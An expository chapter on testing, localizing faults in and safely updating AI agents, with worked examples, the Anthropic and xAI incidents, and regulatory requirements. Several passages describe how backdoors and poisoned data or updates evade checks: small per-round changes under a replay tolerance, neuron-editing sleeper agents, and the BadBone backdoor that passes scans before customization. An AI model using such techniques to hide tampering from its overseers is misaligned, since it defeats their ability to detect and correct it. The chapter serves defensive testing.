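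A larger suite leaves more possible causes for a failure. The 112-test array for ten factors contains 13,440 three-way combinations, counting repeats, and covers all 7,680 different ones. At least 1,920 of them must therefore appear only once, an average of at least 17 per test. If a single test fails, the passing tests can't rule out the combinations that appear only in that test.

The tester can narrow down the cause by changing one factor of the failing image at a time. If the satellite finds the ship when the tanker is replaced with a cargo ship, the type of ship is part of the trigger. Ten extra images are enough to check all ten factors, even if the trigger depends on six of them, as long as the satellite always fails when the trigger is present and none of the new values causes another failure.

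*A Combinatorial Testing-Based Approach to Fault Localization*, by Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues, automates this search in ordinary software with a method called BEN. BEN ranks the suspect combinations of input values and builds new tests for the highest-ranked ones, filling in the rest of each test with the least suspicious values available. If every new test containing a suspect combination fails, BEN reports that combination as the cause. Otherwise it adds the results and ranks the suspects again. For one version of the search program grep, a suite of 121 pairwise tests detected four of 18 faulty variants, and BEN needed an average of 17.5 more tests to locate the faults in those four.

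BEN then compares the lines of code that run in a failing test and in a nearly identical passing one. This doesn't work for a neural network, since most of its weights are used in every answer. Investigators could still compare the activations for two images that differ only in the deck marking.

The method assumes that the same test always gives the same result, which may not be true of an agent. Suppose the three suspects in the small example are equally likely, the backdoor acts half the time when triggered, and a sound satellite fails 1% of tests. If test 6 passes once, the probability that dusk in the open sea is the cause falls from 33% to 20%, not to zero. After five passes it is below 2%. *BayesFLo* (2024) calculates probabilities of this kind for whole test suites, and its case studies include an interface for building machine-learning models. Its assumptions about how failure-causing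 combinations are structured may suit programmers' mistakes better than a trigger that an adversary designed to be unusual.

Testers may also have to trace a failure from the whole system down to a single part. The 2021 framework notes that a faulty part of one satellite can cause a failure that operators first notice in the whole constellation. If the constellation loses track of a ship only when a certain satellite is overhead, testers would examine that satellite next, then its camera, model and control software separately.

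### Locating arrays

Adding tests after a failure takes time, and an adversary may notice them. A locating array avoids the extra round of testing because no two combinations of strength t appear in exactly the same set of tests. Formally, ρ(T₁) ≠ ρ(T₂) whenever T₁ ≠ T₂, where ρ(T) is the set of tests that contain combination T. If at most one combination causes failures, and it does so every time, the failing tests identify it.

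*Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for a printer with four two-valued settings. The version below replaces the printer's settings with the satellite's conditions.

| Test | Light | Sea | Ship | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Cargo | Open sea |
| 2 | Day | Calm | Fishing | Harbour |
| 3 | Day | Rough | Cargo | Harbour |
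| 4 | Day | Rough | Fishing | Open sea |
| 5 | Dusk | Calm | Fishing | Open sea |
| 6 | Dusk | Rough | Cargo | Open sea |
| 7 | Dusk | Rough | Fishing | Harbour |

If only tests 4 and 5 fail, the cause must be a fishing boat in the open sea, because no other pair appears in exactly those two tests. Identifying the cause this way takes at least seven tests, two more than the covering array needs. The gap widens with more factors. For 15 two-valued factors, a covering array of strength 2 needs seven tests, while the smallest locating array that Konishi and colleagues found has 15.

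One wrong result can lead the tester to the wrong cause. If the backdoor does not act in test 4, only test 5 fails, which is the pattern for a calm sea at dusk. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) addresses this with arrays in which the failure patterns of any two possible causes differ in at least a chosen number of tests. For ten factors with three levels each, the paper's smallest array for locating one three-way combination has 132 tests. Requiring a difference of at least two tests raises this to 187.

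They don't give sizes for factors with four levels, but a counting argument sets a minimum for the satellite's ten factors. If an array has N tests, at most N combinations can appear only once, because two that appeared only in the same test would have the same pattern. The other 7,680 − N must appear at least twice. The array contains 120N combinations, counting repeats, so 120N ≥ N + 2(7,680 − N), which gives N ≥ 127. The 112-test covering array therefore can't be a locating array. For routine rounds, the operator may prefer the smaller covering array and add tests after an alarm. A locating array makes more sense if contact with the satellite is brief or rare.

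Searching for two causes at once is much harder. With 20 three-level factors, it requires more than a trillion comparisons between sets of two pairs. Dougherty and colleagues built arrays that locate up to two pairs, but for at most ten such factors. An adversary who plants two backdoors could therefore mislead an investigator whose array is designed to locate only one.

Some combinations are impossible, a further complication that *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) addresses. If tankers use only the oil terminal and no other ships go there, no realistic test can show whether the satellite has trouble with tankers at dusk or with the terminal at dusk.

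### Replaying a learning agent's training

If a satellite keeps learning, its operator can use the chain of checkpoints to check whether the recorded training explains the changes in its weights. The operator repeats the training from the last trusted checkpoint, using the logged data in the same order, with the same code, settings and random seed. If the result matches the present weights, the recorded training accounts for them.

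The operator has to allow some tolerance for rounding differences, which an adversary could exploit by making small changes over many rounds. Suppose rounding moves the weights by a distance of up to 0.01 per round, so the operator accepts differences up to that size. An adversary who adds 0.01 in the same direction in each of 50 rounds would pass the check every time and move the weights by 0.5 in total.

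Replaying all 50 rounds from the trusted checkpoint, without resetting to the logged weights in between, would expose this. If the rounding errors are independent and training doesn't amplify them, they add up to only about 0.01 × √50 = 0.07. But training often amplifies small differences, so the operator should replay the log several times to measure how much the results vary without tampering.

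In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues used this idea outside tamper detection. They proposed proof-of-learning, which lets a model's owner show that they did the work of training it. The owner saves checkpoints and a record of the data, and a verifier repeats selected steps and accepts small differences in the results. Other researchers soon constructed false records that passed the check with less work than real training, partly by exploiting this tolerance. Researchers later argued that nobody understood training well enough to prove such checks secure. For fairly small models, researchers have since made training repeat exactly on different chips, which removes the need for a tolerance. They have also developed zero-knowledge proofs of training, but these still require a lot of computation for large models.

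The satellite's operator is in a better position than the verifier of an unknown model. The ground station signs each record as it arrives, so an adversary can't invent the whole history later. But an adversary who controls the satellite during a round can still send false data for that round.

Replay also can't detect poisoned data, because retraining on the smuggling fleet's innocent-looking voyages reproduces the same weights. The operator needs to check the data separately, and can start by finding the round in which the failure first appeared. This means testing a checkpoint halfway through the log, then one halfway through the part that must contain the change, and so on. With 50 rounds, this takes about six tests if the failure persists once it has appeared. Investigators can then compare that round's images with port records and retrain without the suspicious ones. If this eliminates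 the failure, and removing the same number of random images doesn't, the suspicious images probably caused it. Very gradual poisoning may have no clear starting round, in which case investigators would have to remove images by source or route across the whole log.

For a refund agent with frozen weights, the operator can search its memory the same way, restoring the notes in the order the agent wrote them. Finding one harmful note among 1,000 takes about ten tests.

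### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an investigation into worse answers from Claude, the company's language model. Users began reporting the problem in early August 2025. Anthropic opened the investigation in late August and traced the problem to three overlapping faults rather than an attack.

- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the service spread its load, on 29 August, made it worse.
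- A faulty setting introduced on 25 August sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A software change in late August exposed a bug in the compiler that prepares the model for Google's TPU chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token.

The compiler bug was particularly hard to find. An older workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug came and went depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. A short program that reproduced it gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is the pattern the swap test is designed to detect. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the causes as identified on 12 September and the incident as closed five days later.

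Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. It says these did not reveal the problem because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, the symptoms differed between platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes.

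Checking the weights would not have revealed any of these faults, because they lay in the systems that ran the model. Behaviour tests sent through the live service would have had a better chance, provided the tester spread them over separate sessions. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, 100 independent requests have a 55% chance of at least one reaching it. But later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so 100 requests in one session would have had little more than a 0.8% chance. The tester would also have had to recognise the damage, which an average over all requests would largely hide.

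The other two faults left clearer signs. A simple check for unexpected characters could have caught the second, and Anthropic has added one to its release process. Comparing answers token by token with a trusted copy would probably have exposed the missing tokens, as long as the copy did not use the same faulty compiler. Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluation of the live service.

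### An unauthorized change at xAI

The Grok incident of May 2025 involved a deliberate change to an agent's instructions. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI that someone altered the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok then made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI fixed the problem after a few hours but did not explain how the person got access to the prompt or why the change initially went unnoticed.

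A hash of the prompt in service would have differed from the approved one as soon as the change took effect, while a hash of the weights would still have matched. Behaviour tests could also have caught the change, because the new instruction affected ordinary questions and didn't need a rare trigger, but their timing would have mattered more. If a change like this lasts 12 hours, a weekly test at a random time has a 7% chance of falling within that period. Comparing sister agents would not have helped if they all used the same prompt.

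Investigators can't tell from an altered prompt alone whether the change was authorized, so they need the record of who approved it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI as saying that the change to Grok's prompt bypassed its review process. The company promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts.

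A published prompt is a useful reference only if it matches the one in use. After another Grok incident in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that text xAI blamed for the behaviour did not appear in the published prompt history. He recommended that xAI publish prompts automatically whenever they change, instead of manually. Information about both the xAI and Anthropic cases comes mainly from the companies themselves, and xAI gave outsiders much less technical detail to check.

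### Repairing the agent or rolling it back

xAI returned Grok's prompt to its previous version, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic rolled back the change behind the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and later on Opus 3. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had not been able to reproduce the bug there. An operator may therefore have good reason to roll back before knowing the cause.

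Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, h the harm a compromised agent does per day, D the number of days the investigation will take, and R the cost of rolling back, including lost learning. If the older version is clean, an immediate rollback is worthwhile when

p·h·D > R.

Suppose p is 20%, h is $50,000, D is ten days and R is $60,000. The expected harm from waiting is $100,000, so the operator should roll back now. If restricting the satellite already prevents 90% of the harm, the expected harm falls to $10,000, and it makes more sense to keep the satellite restricted and finish the investigation.

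The operator also has to decide which earlier version to restore. The latest checkpoint before the alarm may already contain the backdoor, so the restored version should predate the earliest sign of tampering and pass tests aimed at the conditions investigators have located. Restoring an older version may also reopen security holes that later updates closed.

Rollback alone won't fix every cause. A satellite restored to clean weights will learn the same faulty behavior again if the poisoned images stay in its training data. An intruder who still has a password can alter the clean version too. Restoring the weights also won't fix a malicious tool or a faulty chip. In these cases, the operator has to remove the data, revoke the access or replace the component, and testers have to check the repair before release.

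Once investigators know the trigger, the operator should test every sister satellite for it, including those that have raised no alarm. If they find no cause, the operator should record the alarm as unexplained rather than false, keep the evidence, and test that satellite more often.

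## Verifying an update before it reaches the field

Once investigators know the cause of an alarm, engineers repair the agent. They might retrain the satellite agent without the poisoned images, correct the refund agent's instructions or replace a malicious tool. Each repair creates a new version of the agent, but testers ran the earlier tests on the old one. They use change-impact analysis to work out which of those results still apply.

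| What changed | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Behaviour tests, backdoor scans, stored answers and their tolerances | Separate checks of the tools and hardware |
| Training data | The check of where the data came from and, once the agent retrains, everything that depends on its weights | Tests of the version in service, until it retrains |
| Instructions | Behaviour tests and stored answers | The hash of the weights and usually the scan of them |
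| Tools | Tests of every task that uses the tool or could use it | Tests of the model without tools |
| Hardware, or the software that runs the model | Exact matches with stored answers, tolerances, response times | File hashes and scans of the model file |

A small update can affect much of an agent's behavior. A language-model agent usually reads the descriptions of all its tools before it picks one, so adding a tool may change how it handles unrelated tasks.

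The operator can store each test result with the hashes of the components it depended on. Suppose the refund agent has 500 tests, of which 120 use the payment tool. If only that tool's code changes, testers rerun those 120 and a random sample of the other 380. A new failure in the sample suggests an unrecorded dependency, so they should then rerun all 500 tests. The satellite's 112-image suite takes less than a minute, so rerunning all of it after every change is easier.

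The developer's list of changes may be incomplete, by mistake or because an intruder added something. The operator should therefore compare the hash of every component with its hash in the old version. If the release notes list only new instructions but the weights differ too, the operator should hold the update until someone explains why.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 240 documented testing practices, points out that an agent with a memory also changes from one week to the next without a declared update. Testers should therefore try the new version with a copy of the memory it will have in service. A refund agent that passes with an empty memory may behave differently once it reads 1,000 old notes.

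### The order of work

The cheapest checks come first, along with those that don't require running the new code.

1. Verify the origin. The operator checks the signature and looks for undeclared differences.
2. Scan the new version for backdoors and compare its weights with those of the version it came from.
3. Rerun the old tests on both versions, with the same inputs.
4. Add tests for the change, including the conditions that caused the original alarm.
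5. Have independent testers repeat the important tests with inputs that the developers have never seen.
6. Release the update to a few agents, then to more.
7. Confirm in the field that each agent loaded the approved files and gives the expected answers.
8. Keep the old version ready for a rollback.

The fourth step needs a precise account of the original failure. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) says that a report of a successful attack should include what the adversary could do, the conditions, the agent's behaviour and how often the attack succeeded. The success rate determines how many retests the repair needs. If an attack worked 60% of the time, an unrepaired agent would resist five attempts in a row only 1% of the time. If the attack worked 10% of the time, the unrepaired agent would resist all five 59% of the time,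 so testers would again need 29 attempts for 95% confidence.

Engineers often use the failing cases to make the repair, so passing them afterward is weak evidence that the repair works. A satellite's AI retrained on 40 images of ships with the suspicious deck marking may have only memorized those images. The independent testers should put the marking on other ships, in other weather and at other angles.

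### Repairs, regressions and the average

An update can raise an agent's average accuracy but make it worse at something important. Suppose testers run both versions of the satellite's model on the same 1,000 images, and the old version gets 900 right while the new one gets 910.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

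The update repairs 40 cases and breaks 30, raising accuracy by one percentage point. If the 30 regressions are scattered at random, the operator may accept them. If most involve tankers near one oil terminal, the update has created a blind spot, and testers can use fault localization to find the conditions that the failures share.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, shows whether the gain could be chance. It ignores the 930 images on which the versions did equally well. If the versions are equally accurate, each of the other 70 is as likely to be a repair as a regression. With c repairs and b regressions, the test calculates

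χ² = (c − b)²/(c + b) = (40 − 30)²/70 = 1.43.

The p-value is about 23%, or 28% with an exact calculation, so these images give no good evidence that the new version is more accurate. If the update had corrected 12 answers and made two others wrong, accuracy would also have risen by one point, but the exact p-value would have been 1.3%. A test for unrelated samples would give about 45% in both cases because it does not account for which answers changed.

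A small p-value doesn't make the regressions acceptable. With 400 repairs and 300 regressions among 10,000 images, the p-value is about 0.02%, so the new version is almost certainly more accurate on average, but it fails on 300 images that the old version handled correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that accurate predictions alone do not make an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings demonstrably safe, because an error in one place can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates.

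The operator therefore needs a separate limit for critical cases, such as no regressions among tankers in a protected area. It should choose these cases before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to decide that the failed ones didn't matter. It also needs enough of them. If an update breaks 3% of critical cases, it has a 22% chance of passing 50 of them without a regression. With 99 cases, the chance falls below 5%. Testing a long series of updates requires more cases.

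Random variation complicates the count for agents that don't always give the same answer. Suppose the refund agent handles each of 1,000 cases correctly 95% of the time. If testers run the same version twice, they can expect about 48 apparent regressions and 48 apparent repairs. They should first compare the old version with itself to measure this variation, then rerun each apparent regression many times on both versions. A case that drops from 19 successes in 20 runs on the old version to 12 in 20 on the new one deserves attention.

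Paired results can also reveal tampering that an average would hide. If five of the 1,000 images contain the trigger for a backdoor in the update, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, less than the gain from the other changes. The paired table lists those five images as regressions, so someone can inspect them and notice the trigger.

### Reusing proofs after a small change

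For small networks, a program called a verifier can try to prove that the network gives the right answer for every input in some region, not only for individual test images. For example, it might prove that the satellite's model still finds a ship in a particular image if every pixel becomes up to 2% brighter or darker. The proof applies to one set of weights, so even a small update invalidates it.

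Proving everything again can take a long time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* that incremental verification speeds this up by reusing the result for a similar network. Many verifiers use branch and bound, in which the verifier calculates limits on the network's output over the whole input region. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem into two smaller cases and tries each.

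Suppose the verifier made 31 splits in the old proof and ended with 32 cases, for 63 calculations in all. For the updated network, it can start with those 32 cases and skip the larger ones that failed before. If all 32 succeed, the proof takes about half as many calculations. If some fail, the verifier splits them further. It checks every case against the new weights and uses the old proof only to decide where to start.

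*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, a tool of this kind that also drops earlier splits that did little to help. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on difficult image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 hidden neurons each.

Olive, a tool from Zhang and colleagues, changes the order of the search to start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. It outperformed earlier tools mainly when there was a counterexample, and it matched IVAN when the property held. Testers can therefore use it to reject bad updates sooner.

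These savings require the old and new networks to have the same architecture and similar weights, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the gain depends on the size of the change. Incremental verification therefore suits light retraining but not replacing a model with a different one. Results for compressed networks were mixed in the *MUC-G4* (2025) experiments. Parts of the old proofs carried over relatively well to quantized networks, but pruning, which removes weights, could increase the computation needed for the search.

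A verifier can also store a template, which consists of limits on the values at a middle layer of a network and a proof that any values within those limits lead to the right answer. If the values in a new verification problem stay within the limits, the verifier can stop at that layer. The proof depends only on the later layers, so it remains valid if an update changes only the earlier ones.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates save time on many related problems for the same network. In a simplified version of their formula, the speed-up is

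1/(1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k the layer with the template, ρ the share of problems that fit it, and c the extra work of creating and checking templates as a share of the normal work. With seven layers, a template after the second and a c of 10%, the verifier is 1.67 times as fast if 70% of problems fit. If only 10% fit, it is about 3% slower than without the template.

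The share that fit varied widely with the data and the training method. Das and colleagues' tool FastCert uses a small sample to determine whether to use templates and where to put them. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. The networks in their study of these limits took small images of handwritten digits as input and had seven layers of 200 neurons, with roughly 400,000 weights in total. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 20,000 times as large.

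### Proving that two versions agree

Some updates should not change the agent's answers, such as when engineers only compress its model to save power. Differential verification tries to prove that the old and new networks give nearly the same outputs for every input in a region. It does this by tracking the difference between their outputs, which is often much smaller than the range of either output.

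A neuron might output 2.00x in the old version and 2.01x in the new one, with x between 0 and 1. If the verifier calculates the two ranges separately, it gets 0 to 2.00 and 0 to 2.01, which only shows that the outputs differ by at most 2.01. If it calculates the difference directly, it gets 0.01x, which is at most 0.01.

The same idea works layer by layer. Let W and W′ be the old and new weights of a layer, h the input to the old layer and h + δ the input to the new one. Ignoring constant terms, the outputs differ by

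W′(h + δ) − Wh = W′δ + (W′ − W)h.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. If both stay small, the final difference does too.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built VeryDiff, a tool based on this principle. It was typically more than ten times as fast as rival tools at proving that numerical outputs differ by less than a chosen ε in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times as fast in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify sprays of particles at the Large Hadron Collider, its median speed-up over a leading general verifier was more than 300-fold.

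VeryDiff didn't help prove that two networks always choose the same category. If the old satellite model scores "ship" at 0.501 and "empty sea" at 0.499, a tiny difference in the new model's scores is enough to reverse the answer. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement that depends on the network's confidence, so that near ties don't prevent a proof. With this requirement, VeryDiff certified more than four times as many cases as the general verifier. In the worst case, the time needed to compare two networks exactly may still grow exponentially with their size.

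If testers prove that the new model agrees with the old one on every image in a region, the update can't have added a backdoor that changes the answer for any of those images. But the proof doesn't rule out a backdoor that both versions share. It also doesn't work for an update meant to change those answers, such as one that removes a backdoor. In that case, testers can try to prove agreement only for regions the repair should not affect.

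### When the update carries the compromise

An adversary can use an update to get into every agent at once, and the update may come from a supplier the operator trusts. The third-party package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the service Postmark. According to Koi Security, the company that exposed the package in September 2025, 15 versions worked properly before the next one began copying users' emails to an outside address.

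The malicious version would have passed a test that checks only whether an email arrives. It would also have passed a test that replaces the email tool with a harmless copy, because the test would never run the new code. To check an update to a tool, testers have to run the real tool on a closed network with a dummy mail server and record everything it sends.

Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, someone published two versions of Microsoft's official package for building agents, Agent Framework, that stole passwords and access keys. The framework worked as usual because both versions used the genuine core. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework, so a tester could have lost credentials just by installing the update to examine it. The test environment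 should therefore contain no real credentials, connect only to approved addresses, and be deleted after each test.

Moving to the next version would not have helped, because the attacker published a second malicious version after the package index had quarantined the first. Going back to version 1.26.0, the last clean one, could not recover stolen keys. Security companies advised users to rebuild affected machines, treat every key on them as stolen, and review permissions for issuing new ones.

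An update with a valid signature can still be malicious. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers took over a publishing process and released malicious versions of 32 packages with supply-chain integrity signatures. The operator still has to compare the new files with the old ones and test the update.

Model weights carry the same risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus, a technique that adds a backdoor to a model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

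Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while implanting neurons tends to make large changes to a few, so the tester has to look at the largest changes as well as the average. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and fine-tuning changes each one's weights by about 1%. If an adversary also changes ten neurons by 100%, the average rises only from 1% to 1.01%, but those ten neurons stand out in a list ranked by size of change.

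Comparing the updated weights with the base model's misses any backdoor already in the base model. An adversary who knows about the check could also try to spread the change over more neurons. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits when asked to look for them. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this method. He is right that catching experimental edits doesn't show how well the method works against someone trying to avoid detection. Comparing weights is still worth doing because it is easy for an operator who has both files.

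### A clean scan before customization

Many teams download a general model, scan it and then adapt it to their own task, but the scan may not remain valid after they adapt the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an experimental attack whose backdoor acts only if the model has been customized through prompt learning and the trigger is present.

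Before customization, the trigger succeeded in 0.10% of attempts in one test, the same as for a clean model. Afterwards, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. The researchers tested six published defences on the poisoned models. Two detectors, ABS and the 2019 trigger-inversion method Neural Cleanse, classified all six models as clean. A third detected the larger models of one type but failed to detect most models of another. One backdoor-removal method suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model so much that it was no longer useful.

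This creates an exception to the table of changes. Prompt learning usually trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The added prompt makes the backdoor usable, so the old scan no longer applies, though an operator who sees an unchanged hash might assume it does. Testers should treat any learned prompt as a change to the model and scan the two together.

A second scan may not be enough either, because the results show only that the defences failed before customization and leave open whether they would succeed after it. The researchers suggest new tests that compare the model's behaviour with the prompt alone, with the trigger alone and across different tasks. For now, a known source for the original model offers better protection than another scan. BadBone is a laboratory demonstration with no known use in deployed systems. It also requires the attacker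 to have a general idea of the customer's task, and the customer to match the model's outputs to categories as the supplier recommends.

### Releasing the update in stages

An update that passes its tests on the ground can run in shadow mode before it replaces the old version. Both versions process the same live images, but only the old version's reports leave the satellite. This gives the operator a paired comparison on real inputs without much risk. Shadow mode works less well for an agent whose actions affect what happens next. If the new version of the refund agent asks a question that the old version would not have asked, the customer never sees it, so the operator can't observe the reply.

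The update next goes to a small group of agents. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends phased fielding, such as releasing limited capabilities or starting with selected users, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. The first group should include every type of hardware and a range of conditions. Some other agents should keep the old version for comparison, so that testers don't mistake the effects of a week of bad weather for a problem with the update.

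Suppose an operator with 200 agents updates ten first and runs 100 tests on each. If a sound version fails 1% of tests, the ten agents will have about ten failures. If the update raises the rate to 5%, they will have about 50. If the operator stops the rollout at 21 failures, a sound update will be stopped less than 0.2% of the time, and the bad one will be stopped almost every time, before the other 190 agents receive it.

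Staged release gives much less protection against a rare trigger, which may not occur during the first stage. The trigger may also be a date, as in one example from Microsoft researchers, where a change of date activated the backdoor. Testers can run a copy of the agent with its clock set forward, trying dates at least until the next planned update. They can't do the same for a trigger they haven't thought of, so the update still needs the checks of origin, data and weights.

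After each stage, the ground station confirms that each satellite has loaded the approved files and sends it the test suite again. A transmission error or a different chip may cause a failure that never appeared on the ground. For agents that keep learning, these tests should start before the first new round of learning, so that the operator has a record of the version it released.

The operator should also test rolling back to the old version. That version may not be able to read notes or settings that the new one has written, and notes from a compromised version may be harmful even if it can read them. The operator should save the old model with its memory and settings where the updated agent can't change them, practise restoring them, and check that the old version still works with current tools.

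### What authorities require after a change

The US defense guidebook says that after a deliberate change to a model, testers may have to revise the test data and performance measures. The data and the new model may also have to be again verified, validated and accredited (officially approved for a particular use). The guidebook recommends planning for this from the start and keeping test teams and equipment available after fielding.

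The guidebook also tells planners to consider recertification under DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. The directive, last revised in January 2023, requires regression testing after changes to check that critical safety features still work. A satellite that only watches ships would not normally fall under it.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI project through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They found a workable basis for repeated delivery and testing, but weak or missing instructions on when to retrain, how to trace a model's versions and how to handle drift. Other documents fill some of these gaps, but project offices have to find and interpret them. The study examined policies and did not measure how real projects perform.

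The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a program that finds strokes on brain scans, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still detects at least a stated share of strokes. The manufacturer can release a change that follows the plan and passes its tests without the new application that a significant change would otherwise usually require.

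The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

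The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk.

| Authority | Change that requires new approval | Change that can go ahead under an earlier approval | Date |
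|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Depends on the change and the system | No general list | Guidebook from February 2025 |
| FDA | A significant change outside the authorized plan | A change that follows the plan and passes its tests | Law from December 2022, final guidance from December 2024 |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | A learning system's changes that the provider defined in the first assessment | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

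The EU has postponed both dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The first date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about hiring or credit, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so an update can bring an older system within the Act.

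Approving changes in advance makes sense for agents that need frequent updates, because a full review of each one would also delay security fixes. But a poisoned update can follow an approved plan exactly. If the smuggling fleet has corrupted the satellite's training images, engineers may retrain the agent by the agreed method, meet every accuracy target, and still produce a poisoned update. The plan should therefore also specify how to check the source of the data, compare the new weights with the old ones, and handle regressions in critical cases.

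## Keeping the evidence valid over many rounds of testing and updating

A satellite may go through the cycle of testing and updating dozens of times, and some problems appear only with repetition. Developers who keep using the same test set gradually fit their models to it, and the small losses that each test permits add up. If the operator replaces the reference after every update, slightly altered behaviour can become the new standard. The adversary may also supply the images for the next update.

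### How a test set wears out

Suppose developers try 20 updates on the same 1,000 images and keep the ones that score higher. Some of these score higher only because they happen to suit those images. The next update builds on them, so the score can keep rising while the satellite gets no better at finding ships. *PACE* (2026) describes this as running many significance tests without correcting for their number, and calls it the near-universal practice among agents that modify themselves. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points to the same pattern in a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass.

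Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately exploits the test set. The starting model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases, learned only whether each one passed, and continued in the same direction after a pass. When each test allowed a 10% chance of wrong approval, with no correction for the number of tests, at least one inferior model was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Stricter limits that accounted for the number of tests kept the rate of wrong approvals at 10%.

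These stricter limits also reject good updates. In a second simulation, most of the 15 possible updates were improvements, but a standard correction approved only two on average. Methods that, when an update passes, give its test's share of the permitted error to later tests approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The final models had an average AUC of 0.80 with the best of these methods and 0.75 with the standard correction.

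### How many cases a series of updates needs

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that calculates in advance how large a test set has to be. The operator writes a condition, such as "the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one", and chooses the error tolerance, the reliability and the number of updates to test. The system then reports to developers whether each update passes. If the result is too close to call, the operator's settings determine whether it counts as a pass or a fail, and an operator worried about tampering should choose fail.

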